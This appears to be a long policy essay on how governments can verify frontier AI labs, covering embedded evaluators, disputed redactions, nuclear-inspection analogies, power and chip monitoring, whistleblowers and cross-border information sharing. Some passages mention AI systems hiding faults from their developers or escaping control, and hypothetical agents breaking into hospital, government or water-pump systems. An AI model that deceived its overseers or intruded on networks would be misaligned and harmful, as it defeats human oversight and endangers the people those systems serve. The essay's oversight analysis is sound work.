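An auditor usually visits a company, checks it against a standard and gives an opinion. An embedded evaluator works inside the lab with continuing access to its staff, systems and records, and can therefore follow a problem for months. Labs have begun to offer both. The signatories of the White House Accord pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators, and Illinois's SB 315 requires audits.

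Unlike financial auditors, AI auditors have no agreed set of rules to check against. Cotra points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. For now, she would prefer outside investigators to work like scientists, forming hypotheses about the risk and publishing their evidence. An official who reads that a lab has "passed an audit" should ask what standard the auditor used.

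In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators and wrote that they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed within days and said that assessors should have "editorial independence". But Reuters, citing two people familiar with the talks, reported that as late as 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic told Reuters that this description did not fit all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. By 8 October Anthropic seemed to have softened its position.

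On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun work with access similar to employees'. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR staff have company laptops, desks and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged documents or the models' design. The last exclusion could matter for compute accounting, because an evaluator who doesn't know how a model uses its parameters can't apply the rule of thumb for estimating training operations with much confidence.

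Anthropic is developing three levels of access.

| Level | What the evaluator sees | Who controls publication | Evaluator in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Material for one narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve the report | SecureBio, on chemical and biological weapons |
| Second | More information | The evaluator, though Anthropic can require redactions | None announced |
| Third | Roughly what an employee on the risk team sees | The evaluator, though Anthropic can require redactions | METR |

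At the second and third levels, evaluators can publicly challenge a redaction without revealing what it covers. The first level is hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise, since an evaluator who needs the company's approval to publish is under its editorial control. Anthropic presents the first level as a stage for new evaluators while they learn how its models work and the two sides build trust. It has said it would consider giving SecureBio wider rights later. Another of its evaluators is Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. In September, Anthropic and Faculty had still not settled what Faculty could see or how it would report.

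OpenAI has said less about its terms. In September it proposed that labs and assessors agree on scope and access before testing, and that assessors disclose their methods and any conflicts of interest. In December, thezvi wrote in *AI #197* that OpenAI had announced it would allow "at least some form of embedded evaluators".

The labs still choose their own evaluators. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR goes further and takes no payment, but a lab that disliked its findings could invite someone else next time. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

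METR and Redwood were unusually open about this pressure. They stood by their findings on the Hugging Face break-in and said that, apart from the confidential information OpenAI redacted, nothing important to their conclusions had been removed. But they acknowledged that OpenAI's comments had led them to change the report's structure, emphasis and tone. They also said that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after an accident had influenced some of their decisions about what to write and redact. Officials should assume that evaluators who don't mention this pressure feel it too.

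Evaluators also face limits on whom they can tell about their findings. A contract that Reuters saw can stop an evaluator from publishing a lab's confidential information without the lab's consent, and such terms are normal between technology companies and their contractors. The announced arrangements don't give foreign governments a right to hear from an evaluator directly. If METR's staff found that a model had entered a hospital network in Portugal, they might have to rely on Anthropic to tell the Portuguese government. A government negotiating with a lab could ask for an exception that lets evaluators warn the affected country about an urgent danger.

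Labs and evaluators have also discussed a rule that would stop people embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. The rule would protect secrets but make it harder to compare labs. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models for a single report on the risk that agents cause harm inside the companies. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies could decide which non-public evidence appeared in the public version, but they had no editorial control over that version. If each lab had its own evaluators, a government might end up with four reports that it couldn't compare.

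### What Anthropic removed from METR's report

In November 2026 the British Parliament became involved in a dispute over evidence Anthropic had removed from a METR report. People can easily exaggerate what the company removed.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes the 11 weeks METR spent inside the company. The terms let Anthropic redact any non-public information, and let METR disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether the findings depended on it. METR says it was free to share its highest-level conclusions, but that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions. METR also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

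Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November. According to Faisal (2026), in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*, he asked for the full report by 4 December, or a reason for each redaction. Anthropic replied on 4 December without giving separate reasons. It repeated its concern about helping other developers go faster, and said it could not give the committee the report or the missing information. The same day, Byrne asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that a reason not to publish something does not justify refusing to show it privately to a parliamentary committee.

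The two sides agree that Anthropic removed important evidence but disagree about who should be allowed to see it. Byrne's distinction is a good one, because other developers would learn nothing from a document that the committee kept secret. Anthropic might fear that the politicians on the committee would leak it, or that every other parliament would ask for the same thing, but it made neither argument in its letter.

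The redactions affect some of METR's conclusions more than others. Readers can still challenge the headline figure, that Anthropic's benchmark scores are rising 1.9 times as fast as before, because METR published alternative estimates and possible explanations for them. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices of method, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers.

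The forecast is much harder to check. According to Infobae, METR saw no sign of a major obstacle that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this conclusion, and its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the work. Anthropic redacted the analysis of those obstacles, as thezvi pointed out. A government deciding how fast to prepare would probably care more about the forecast than about last year's speed, but it has to take the forecast largely on trust.

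METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. NDTV reported some disagreement within METR's own team. A second group of experts might therefore reach a different view from the same evidence, even if everyone was honest. This is part of Cotra's case for publishing evidence. Outsiders will usually have to trust that an evaluator isn't lying, but they shouldn't also have to trust its judgement on every difficult scientific question. They also need the evidence to tell a demanding evaluator from a friendly one.

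Anthropic could address most of Byrne's concern without sending the report to anyone. It could let two or three AISI specialists read the full version at its London office and tell the committee whether, and how strongly, the evidence supports the conclusions. Committee members would still not see the evidence themselves, but they would no longer depend on METR alone.

The November report is not a fair test of the new embedded evaluators. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said the work began well before the commitment to embed evaluators and was separate from that commitment, according to ETV Bharat. Anthropic could also redact any non-public information from the November report, but it says it can require only "narrowly defined" redactions from METR's embedded team. If the embedded team's first reports have just as many gaps, the new wording will have made little difference.

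### Turning promises into rules

At the end of November, Amodei published a second part of his essay, which sets out principles for AI legislation. They include risk assessments, testing and auditing, and independent evaluators, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Anthropic's letter to Byrne mentions another principle, a speed limit on AI systems that improve their own successors.

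A speed limit would work only if someone could measure the speed well enough to enforce it. METR had better access to Anthropic than almost any outsider has had to a frontier lab, yet its 95% confidence interval for the acceleration ran from 1.5 to 2.8 times. If a law had set the limit at twice the earlier pace, Anthropic could have used these figures to argue that it was within the limit, and a regulator to argue that it was far over. Lawmakers may do better to limit things that inspectors can count, such as the operations in a training run or the kinds of task a lab may leave to AI without human approval.

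The version of California's SB 813 that State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025 would let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models. A developer whose model was certified would gain a defence against some lawsuits over injury or property damage. This would give labs a strong reason to submit to checks, but an equally strong one to look for the most lenient certifier. The reliability of the checks would therefore depend heavily on the attorney general's willingness to reject weak certifiers.

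AB 1405, from Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and would give people a way to report misconduct by auditors. A public register would help a foreign official who had never heard of the firm that signed a lab's report. Legislators often rewrite bills like these, so anyone who plans to rely on either bill should check its latest text and whether it became law.

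In Britain, Byrne's committee wants a new regulator, separate from AISI, that could require independent verification of a developer's safety claims and delay a model's deployment. The committee had heard that evaluators have no guaranteed access to models, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. Such a regulator could have demanded the evidence that Byrne had to request, at least for models on sale in Britain, though the US government could still have obstructed it.

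Governments without such laws can still use the evaluators that labs have already let in. METR chose what to investigate at Anthropic, and a foreign ministry might ask different questions. The ministry could send the lab a short list of questions and ask it to let the embedded team answer them. It might ask how many models the lab has trained this year using more than 10²⁶ operations, whether the lab's declared training runs account for the use of its chips, and whether its agents have entered any system in the ministry's country. Each answer could be a number or a yes or no, so the evaluators could give it without revealing how the lab trains its models.

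## Finding activity that was never reported

Testing the models a lab has declared cannot reveal one it left out. Inspectors have to look for traces of models elsewhere, in job logs, invoices and conversations with staff, and check whether each trace leads to a declared model. If a lab has four models and declares three, and every trace is equally likely to lead to any of the four, the chance that ten traces all lead to declared models is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%. Ten matches would then be good evidence that the list was complete. But a lab that wants to hide a model will keep it out of the ordinary logs and tell few people about it, so ten matches from records the lab supplied would be much weaker evidence.

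Nuclear inspectors learned this in Iraq, after years of checking declarations that left out a weapons programme.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons use their nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. Until the early 1990s, it relied mainly on accounting. A country declared its material, and inspectors visited the declared places, measured what was there and compared it with the country's records. Richard Hooper, who later managed the reform of this system, wrote in an IAEA article (2003) that it worked reliably for declared material but had little ability to show whether a declaration was complete, and that inspectors tacitly assumed it was.

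Iraq's main nuclear research centre was at Tuwaitha, south of Baghdad. Hooper took part in 15 inspections in Iraq. In PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, an oral history from a US government laboratory, he recalls that before 1991 the agency could enter only four locations at Tuwaitha: two reactors, a fuel store and a small pilot plant. The site had hundreds of buildings behind an earth bank more than 30 metres high. Every part of Iraq's weapons programme had started there, but the inspectors who visited were not seeing the buildings used for that work.

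Iraq's nuclear weapons programme went undetected for a decade, according to Baute's *Timeline IRAQ* (2004). Davis and Kay estimate in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* that it employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers and may have cost $5 billion to $10 billion.

Iraq's unreported uranium enrichment programme became known only after the country lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in Iraq. Even then, Iraq buried its enrichment equipment, dug it up again and moved it between sites by convoy, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Inspectors photographed one convoy leaving by a back entrance while guards held them up at the front gate. Iraqi officials described another site, Tarmiya, as a chemical plant. A veteran of America's wartime bomb project sorted the inspectors' photographs of Tarmiya into two piles and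 recognised two stages of enrichment, because he had seen the same layout at Oak Ridge in Tennessee.

Baute, who led the IAEA's Iraq office, thinks the agency could have learned more before the war if it had been able to combine a fuller Iraqi declaration with published sources and information from other governments. The reform that followed let it do this.

### What the Additional Protocol added

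In May 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model agreement called the Additional Protocol, which countries can accept on top of their existing safeguards. A country that accepts it must report on its whole nuclear industry, from uranium mines to waste, and on related research and the manufacture and export of sensitive equipment. Inspectors can enter any building on a nuclear site at short notice, and can take dust or soil samples outside declared sites. The Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* puts the minimum notice at 24 hours for a location the country has not declared, and at two hours for certain inspections of declared facilities.

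The agency also began to assess each country as a whole instead of one facility at a time. Its analysts check whether a country's imports fit its declared programme, whether its research makes sense given its plans, and whether it has really closed the plants it says it has closed. They compare their findings with news reports, trade journals, commercial satellite images and tips from other governments, and ask the country to explain anything that doesn't fit. An outside government can use much the same method on an AI lab, without new legal powers, by comparing the lab's declared models with its chip purchases, job adverts and published research.

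Even when an assessment succeeds, the International Atomic Energy Agency concludes only that it found "no indication" of undeclared nuclear material or activities, according to Hiroshima for Peace. The system also depends on countries' consent. By November 2022, 134 countries without nuclear weapons had ratified an Additional Protocol, but Iran had stopped applying its own in February 2021.

Cooperation matters more for checking that a declaration is complete than for checking that it is correct, because inspectors may need access to people and places that the law doesn't oblige a country to show them. The IAEA article contrasts two cases from the early 1990s. South Africa cooperated closely through a long and difficult review that eventually succeeded. North Korea cooperated at first but became less helpful as problems surfaced, and a decade later the agency still could not say whether the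 country's first declaration had been complete. If a lab answers easy questions quickly and then stops answering, it may have something to hide, or its lawyers may just be worried about the later questions.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Secretly removing uranium from a store leaves a shortage that an inspector can detect, but copying a model's weights to another building leaves the original in place, so an inspector who examines it will find nothing missing.

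Uranium enrichment also sheds particles that inspectors can collect by wiping surfaces with a cloth. Baute calls this sampling one of the most effective tools in nuclear verification. A training run leaves no such residue, and its logs belong to the lab.

Some of Iraq's machinery had few plausible uses outside a weapons programme, whereas the same AI chip can be used to train a model or to answer customers' questions. An inspector who found undeclared chips would still have to work out what they had been used for.

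The IAEA can also time its visits according to how long a country would need to turn its nuclear material into material for a weapon. In 2003 it normally allowed three months between checks on the plutonium in spent fuel for this reason. Nobody can give a similar figure for AI, since a lab could start using a new model on the day it finishes training.

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory rather than searching for secret data centres, because only a few companies make the chips and because a lab can spread one training run over many sites, perhaps with as few as 5,000 chips at each. Tracking would need to start with a reliable count of existing chips and prevent smuggling afterwards. It could show how much computing power a lab has, but not what the lab has trained.

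### The argument against secret development

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in April 2025 that a company might build artificial general intelligence (AGI) and keep it secret for months. He defines AGI as a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. In his essay for the AI Futures Project, *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he guesses that companies usually announce a frontier capability three to nine months after it first exists. He expects them to wait longer as their models improve, because their leaders will fear a public backlash, faster rivals and government attempts to stop them.

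In that case, a few dozen people would have to decide whether the most powerful system in the world was trustworthy, who could use it, and which warnings to ignore. Some faults could make a system try to hide them from its developers. Kokotajlo thinks at least a few such faults are likely in a hurried project, and missing even one could be catastrophic. If the system worked as intended, the same few people would have enormous power over everyone else. Openness would reduce both dangers by letting far more researchers look for faults and letting the public see what was happening.

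*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) raises a similar worry on economic grounds. Most of its authors work at Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI. AI researchers are scarce and expensive, so if a model can do their work, a lab may earn more in the long run by using it to build the next model than by selling access to it, which would also help competitors. Stix and colleagues therefore expect labs to release less of their best work as models get closer to doing the work of AI researchers.

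Their paper calculates how fast a lab might pull ahead. It assumes that better algorithms normally cut the computing needed for a given level of performance to a third each year. If AI researchers turned this threefold yearly gain into a ninefold one, the lab would make a normal year's progress in half a year, since 9^(1/2) = 3. The paper describes this as tripling the rate of progress, but the rate only doubles. METR's estimate for Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 was close, at 1.9 times, although METR measured benchmark scores and not efficiency.

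Because this progress comes from software, the lab would not need more buildings or chips, and outsiders watching for either might see nothing unusual until the lab was far ahead. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) adds that most legal duties begin when a lab releases a model, so regulators know least while the lab itself is still discovering the risks.

There is limited evidence for long gaps. Stix and colleagues cite GPT-4's six months inside OpenAI, and a speech model that OpenAI finished in late 2022 and made public in early 2024. An Anthropic employee said the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out. These cases are consistent with Kokotajlo's guess for some models. But people know about them only because someone at the company chose to talk, so they can't show how long companies keep models secret when nobody does.

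The prediction that labs will sell less has not come true so far. OpenAI and Anthropic both released several models in the autumn of 2026, although Anthropic limited Mythos to selected partners and AISI's directors warned that some internal models may never be released. Labs seem to be selling a great deal while withholding some of their strongest systems, a milder version of what the Apollo paper describes.

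### The case for secrecy

Labs also have good reasons to keep quiet. A thief who learns that a company has an unusually capable model knows what to steal. A company that finds a weakness in encryption, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026, needs time to warn people before it publishes. Labs can also delay a release out of caution, as when OpenAI used the early version of its speech model for safety research before releasing it.

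A lead over rivals may be worth protecting for everyone's sake. A company that is six months ahead can spend two months on safety and still be first, but if it announces a breakthrough, competitors learn that the approach works and can commit their own chips to it. Scher and Thiergart accept a version of this argument for countries. They write that if the United States kept its lead through export controls and very strong security, it could control frontier development through domestic rules, and the world might not need an international agreement, at least in the short term. Other governments may find this less comforting, since they would depend entirely on the United States.

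Kokotajlo used to believe openness would make the race worse. He now thinks rivals are already racing nearly as hard as they can, and that China's government will find out what American labs are doing whether or not the American public does. He compares this with the Manhattan Project, which hid the atomic bomb from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. According to *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, security experts at major labs have told him Chinese intelligence has probably already penetrated their companies.

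If they are right, secrecy does less to stop China than defenders of secrecy think. It could still work against criminals and weaker states that have no spies inside the labs. It is also hard to predict whether rivals would speed up after an announcement, and Kokotajlo says he is not confident in his view.

A lab could tell a few officials that a model exists and roughly what it can do while protecting the dangerous details, as with the American government's classified reviews. Kokotajlo wants the public to know that much too. He proposes that labs publish their best internal test scores and give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to the models their own staff use. The scores would reveal little about how to build the model, but giving that many more people access would give thieves more targets.

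Stix and colleagues suggest a measure that is easier to accept: a system card that the lab writes before it starts using a model internally and shares with selected government agencies. They think governments could offer energy and better security in return. Few foreign ministries could help protect a lab in California, but a country where the lab wants to build a data centre can bargain with land and electricity.

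### Signs visible from abroad

Without such an agreement, an outside government has to look for contradictions between what a lab says and what other evidence suggests.

| Sign | What it can reveal | Common false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | How much computing a company could have | Replacements for old chips; chips that a cloud company bought to rent to others |
| Electricity use | The size of a site and when it is working hard | Hot weather, more customers, other tenants |
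| Satellite images | New buildings, cooling equipment and power lines | Ordinary data centres |
| Hiring | A new field of work, such as biology or chip design | Staff turnover; adverts for posts the company never fills |
| Changes in publication | A subject that researchers have stopped discussing | Commercial secrecy; authors who changed jobs |
| Employees' reports | The name, purpose and dates of a particular model | Rumours, grudges, or a partial view of a project |
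| Intelligence | Plans and messages that the lab would never disclose | Sources who invent or embellish; deliberate deception |

Chip sales are a good starting point because a large order is hard to hide from the supplier. But a lab may rent computing from a cloud company, and the sales records then show the cloud company's name. Google designs its own AI chips, so its purchases are harder to follow in other firms' sales figures.

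Procurement records and satellite images can prove little on their own, as the case of Iraq shows. From 2002 the IAEA reviewed every contract to export goods to the country. It also had high-resolution commercial satellite images. Baute writes that neither was nearly enough to establish what was happening there, although the images were useful for preparing inspections. With no inspectors in Iraq between the end of 1998 and late 2002, people could read ambiguous evidence in the most alarming way. When inspectors returned, they found no sign that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. A government that watches a lab only from a distance could make the same mistake and accuse a company of hiding a model based on a new building and some job adverts.

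Secret work can occasionally be detected when researchers stop publishing on a subject. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing work on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that the Americans were probably building a bomb. He was right, but the change stood out because scientists had published freely on fission until shortly before. AI companies already withhold research for commercial reasons, so a similar change would stand out less.

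Intelligence agencies can look for unreported activity directly, but a US ally caught spying on an American lab would probably lose any access the lab had voluntarily given it.

A rough calculation shows why no single sign is enough. Suppose one lab in 20 is hiding a major project, and a certain sign appears at 80% of labs that are hiding one and 20% of labs that aren't. Seeing the sign raises the chance that a lab is hiding a project from 5% to about 17%, so most labs that show it are not hiding one. A second, independent sign of the same quality would raise the chance to 46%, and a third to 77%.

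Those figures depend on the signs being independent, and many are not. A lab preparing an ordinary product launch may buy chips, use more electricity and hire staff in the same month. An analyst should treat these three as closer to one sign than three, and look for a different kind of evidence, such as an employee's account or a model name in a leaked file.

### What electricity data can detect

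Electricity use seems a promising sign of unreported activity because computation requires it, but a hidden run would have to be large before anyone noticed.

Ten thousand chips would take about 289 days to reach 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's SB 53, and would use about 1.6% of the power of a very large data centre. This assumes that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, after allowing for time lost to waiting and faults, which gives 4 × 10¹⁸ a second for all of them. If each chip draws 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, the run draws 15 of the data centre's 946 megawatts.

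The lab could finish sooner by using more chips, but the run would then be easier to see.

| Chips on the hidden run | Days to reach 10²⁶ operations | Power drawn | Share of a 946-megawatt site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 579 | 7.5 megawatts | 0.8% |
| 10,000 | 289 | 15 megawatts | 1.6% |
| 30,000 | 96 | 45 megawatts | 4.8% |
| 100,000 | 29 | 150 megawatts | 15.9% |

The total energy is the same in every row, about 104 gigawatt-hours, which the whole site would use in less than five days at full power. The lab can draw less power at a time by spreading that use over a longer period.

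To spot the run, an analyst would need to predict accurately how much power the declared work should use. If the prediction could be off by 5% either way, an undeclared load below about 47 megawatts could go unnoticed. That is enough power for around 31,500 chips, which could complete the run in 92 days. To find the 10,000-chip run, the analyst would need to predict the site's consumption to within about 1.6%, and hot weather could change the cooling load by more than that. More efficient chips would make the run even harder to find. If they did twice as much work for the same power, the 289-day run would use only 0.8% of the site's consumption.

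The calculation also assumes a meter at the site. A foreign government is more likely to have planning documents, a utility's published forecasts and perhaps thermal satellite images, all of which are less precise than a meter.

Power data can therefore show that a company has built a huge new site, that a supposedly closed site is running, or that a site is too small for the work its owner claims to do there. It can also set an upper limit on a site's total computing, but that limit is very high. Over 289 days at full power, the 946-megawatt site could perform about 63 runs of 10²⁶ operations. Power data cannot reveal one hidden run inside a large, busy site, or distinguish training from serving customers. A separate 15-megawatt building would be visible, but it would look like many other data centres. A copied model or a better algorithm may not produce any extra electricity use to detect.

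Compute accounting, which needs the lab's own job records, could help find unreported activity at declared sites. For everything else, the people who work at the lab are probably the best source.

### What employees may tell a foreign government

An employee can reveal that a lab has a particular model it has not declared, which no satellite can do. But Iraq's weapons programme shows that big secrets do not always leak, even when tens of thousands of people work on them. Those people lived under a dictatorship and had far more to fear than an engineer in California, but a lab also needs far fewer people. Kokotajlo expects companies to divide projects into closed teams and let AI do much of the work, so fewer staff would know enough to report anything.

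California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not use a contract to stop them from reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law itself. Large developers must also give them an anonymous way to report inside the company.

An engineer who runs the data centre and notices an unlisted training run would probably fall outside that group. California's general whistleblower law covers employees in any job, but it protects reports of suspected lawbreaking, and no American law requires a lab to list all its models. The engineer might therefore have information that an outside government wants but no violation to report.

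Confidentiality agreements add to the risk. Lab employees normally promise not to reveal internal information, and some companies have gone further. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, even though he could have lost his vested shares. OpenAI dropped the terms after journalists reported them. Baker and colleagues cite press reports from the same year that leading AI companies had suppressed whistleblowers.

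An American contract generally can't prevent someone from reporting a crime to American authorities. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects a person who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a lawyer or to a federal, state or local official, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The act does not mention foreign officials.

No general American law forbids a lab employee to speak to a foreign government, so an engineer can discuss public information or give a personal opinion about whether the industry is being careful. But the Economic Espionage Act of 1996 makes it a crime, punishable by up to 15 years in prison, to disclose a trade secret without permission while knowing or intending that this will benefit a foreign government. The existence of an unreleased model could count as a trade secret if the company profits from keeping it quiet. Prosecutors might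 never bring such a case against someone who warned an ally about a danger, but an engineer could not rely on that. Separate laws apply if the information is classified or subject to export controls.

Staff outside the United States are better protected. British law protects workers who disclose certain dangers and crimes in the public interest, even when the events happen abroad, and it cancels contract terms that would stop them. The protection depends partly on who receives the report, so Britain should make sure AISI is on the official list of recipients. In the EU, Article 87 of the AI Act extends EU whistleblower rules, which also cover contractors and former staff, to breaches of the Act. A person who reasonably believed that the Act applied to an internal model would keep this protection even if a court later disagreed. But these laws can't prevent the American parent company from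 suing in the United States.

A government that negotiates access with a lab can use the same agreement to remove part of the legal risk for employees who report to it. The lab could give its employees written permission to tell named officials about undeclared models, or about incidents that affect the country, without handing over code or training methods. That permission would resolve the conflict with their confidentiality agreements and most of the trade-secret problem, but it could not override classification or export controls. A lab that refused this narrow exception would have to explain why its staff should not be free to correct its declaration.

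Officials also need to test what they hear. Baute warns that defectors can embellish or invent stories that nobody can verify. But when Hussein Kamel, who had supervised Iraq's weapons programmes, fled in 1995, his departure helped inspectors before they had confirmed anything he said. Iraq expected him to talk, so it handed over many documents and let inspectors meet staff it had kept from them.

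An employee's report can also help uncover unreported activity if it leads to a precise question. The government could ask the lab whether it has trained any model above a certain size since March, and compare the answer with the employee's report. It should ask several labs at once and include questions on other subjects. If only six people know about the model, a question about it alone could help their employer identify who reported it.

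## Sharing lab information among governments

Suppose American testers find that an unreleased model can, without human help, take over a make of water-pump controller used by water companies in 60 countries. The lab and the US government know about the danger, but everyone else depends on one of them to pass on the warning.

| Design | Who holds the raw information | Who can block it | What happens when governments disagree |
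|---|---|---|---|
| The host government passes on summaries | The lab and the host government | The host government, or the lab if its consent is needed | The host government's view prevails, because nobody else has the evidence |
| Labs report to several governments | The lab and every government that gets a report | The lab, or the host government through export controls or classification | Each government acts on its own reading, in its own market |
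| Governments inspect jointly | The lab, which shows it to the inspectors on site | The lab or the host government, by refusing entry | Inspectors argue over the same evidence and can publish separate conclusions |
| An international body receives declarations | The body's staff, as well as the lab | Any government that forbids its labs to declare | The body's rules decide, usually through a vote of member states |

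Summaries are the quickest to arrange, because Washington could send a warning about the pumps the same day through its existing contacts with allies. But if American officials thought the risk was small, Canadian officials with only a summary would have no evidence to dispute that judgment.

If a lab reported to several governments, they could compare their copies and notice if one had received less information than another. But each copy would also be another target for thieves, and the lab's lawyers would probably write every report with the strictest regulator in mind.

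Joint inspection is the best way to settle a dispute about facts. German and American inspectors who had watched the model attack the same controller could hardly disagree about whether the attack had worked, even if they disagreed about what to do. But a visit might take weeks to arrange, so joint inspection is a poor way to send a warning.

An international body that held labs' declarations would most help countries whose questions no lab has a reason to answer. It would need staff, money and secure storage, and its members would first have to agree on what labs must declare.

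The United States could block all four designs at American labs. Other governments would know if it refused to let joint inspectors in, but they might never learn if it left a finding out of a summary.

### What went wrong at BCCI

Banks that operate in many countries pose a similar problem. Banking supervisors call the country where a bank is based the "home" country and those where it has branches "host" countries, so a bank's home supervisor corresponds to a lab's host government.

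The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and regulators, agreed in 1975 on how to divide the supervision of international banks. In 1983 it added that a banking group's home supervisor should examine the group's worldwide business as a whole. No supervisor did this properly for the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI). Its holding company was in Luxembourg, its two main banking subsidiaries were in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands, and its managers ran the group from London. Luxembourg's regulator had little authority over the holding company, which was not a bank, and almost all of the group's business was elsewhere. Until 1987 different firms audited the two subsidiaries, so neither firm had a full view of the money moving between the subsidiaries.

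That year, supervisors from Luxembourg, Britain, Spain and Switzerland formed a "college" to share what they knew, and others joined later. In April 1990 the accountants Price Waterhouse, by then the group's only auditor, told the Bank of England that some transactions were false or deceitful. BCCI stayed open for another 15 months while supervisors worked on a rescue with its main shareholders in Abu Dhabi. In March 1991 the Bank of England ordered a fuller investigation, which found fraud on a very large scale. Supervisors in several countries closed BCCI on 5 July, and customers in about 70 countries lost access to their money.

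The college's members could share only the information they had, and they relied heavily on the same managers and auditors. Five governments that received the same American summary of a lab's tests would be in much the same position. They would all be relying on one opinion, and if it was wrong, their agreement would make it look more reliable than it was.

In 1992 the Basel Committee responded with minimum standards. A capable home supervisor must oversee the whole banking group and be able to collect information from its foreign branches. A bank needs consent from both its home country and the host country before it opens a branch abroad. If the host country's supervisor finds that these conditions are not met, it can restrict the bank or keep it out.

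Outside governments could apply the same rule to AI. They could let hospitals and power companies use a lab's models only if the lab's host government supervises all of its models, including those the lab uses internally, and is allowed to share its findings with them. The American review under the June 2026 order would not meet this standard, because it is voluntary and covers only hacking ability.

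In a December 2026 essay in Foreign Affairs, Robert Trager, who studies AI governance at Oxford, proposes a new international standards body for AI based on the boards that govern global finance. He sees little hope at present of a binding treaty between the United States and China on the pace of development, but a standards body would not need one. The Basel Committee's banking standards, for example, have no legal force of their own. They matter because members write them into national law and can shut out banks that fall short. An AI body's rules would do little unless some members were prepared to keep a popular product off their markets.

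### American inspectors and Chinese audits

American law requires any firm that audits a company listed on a US stock exchange to accept inspections by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which checks the quality of audits. For more than a decade, China refused to let the board fully inspect audit firms there, citing state secrets and national sovereignty.

In December 2020 Congress required US exchanges to stop trading a company's shares if the board could not inspect the company's auditor for three years in a row. About 200 Chinese companies were at risk. On 26 August 2022 the board signed an agreement with two Chinese authorities that let it choose which firms and audits to examine, see complete working papers, keep the information it needed, and question staff. Inspectors had to follow special procedures when viewing certain sensitive material, such as personal data.

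After signing the agreement, the board sent more than 30 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks to find out whether China would keep its word. They examined eight audits by two firms, KPMG Huazhen and PwC Hong Kong, and found serious deficiencies in seven. The board waited until that December, after these inspections, to withdraw its finding that China was obstructing it. A year later, it fined three Chinese firms.

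A government negotiating access to a lab could copy several parts of this arrangement. Inspectors should choose what they examine, and both sides should treat the agreement as unproven until an inspection has worked. They should also agree on one public description of the terms. In 2022 the American board stressed its direct access to papers and people, while China's securities regulator said the Americans would get documents through Chinese officials, who would also take part in interviews.

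Some of the most sensitive companies avoided inspection. Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and Sinopec, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. A lab could likewise keep its strongest model out of a market to avoid inspectors.

The agreement also depended on a penalty that few governments could match. China accepted inspectors because its companies wanted American investors.

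### Managed access to chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, goes further than the banking standards or the audit agreement. Any member can request a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member country. The treaty's organisation, the OPCW, must give the country at least 12 hours' notice before inspectors arrive at its border. The OPCW's 41-member executive council can stop an inspection it considers frivolous, abusive or beyond the treaty's scope, but only if 31 members vote to do so within 12 hours.

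The inspected country can then use managed access, which means inspection under agreed limits that protect secrets unrelated to the question being checked. It may remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can limit chemical analysis to whether particular banned or controlled substances are present, and let inspectors choose a set number of buildings to inspect instead of opening all of them. If it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the inspectors' concern another way.

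Inspectors could use the same approach to find out whether a lab's agents had entered a foreign government's network. The lab would search its complete logs for the network's addresses while the inspectors watched, and show them only the matches. The inspectors would also choose a few days at random and read those days' logs with customers' names and research code blacked out. This could answer the question without showing the inspectors how the lab trains its models.

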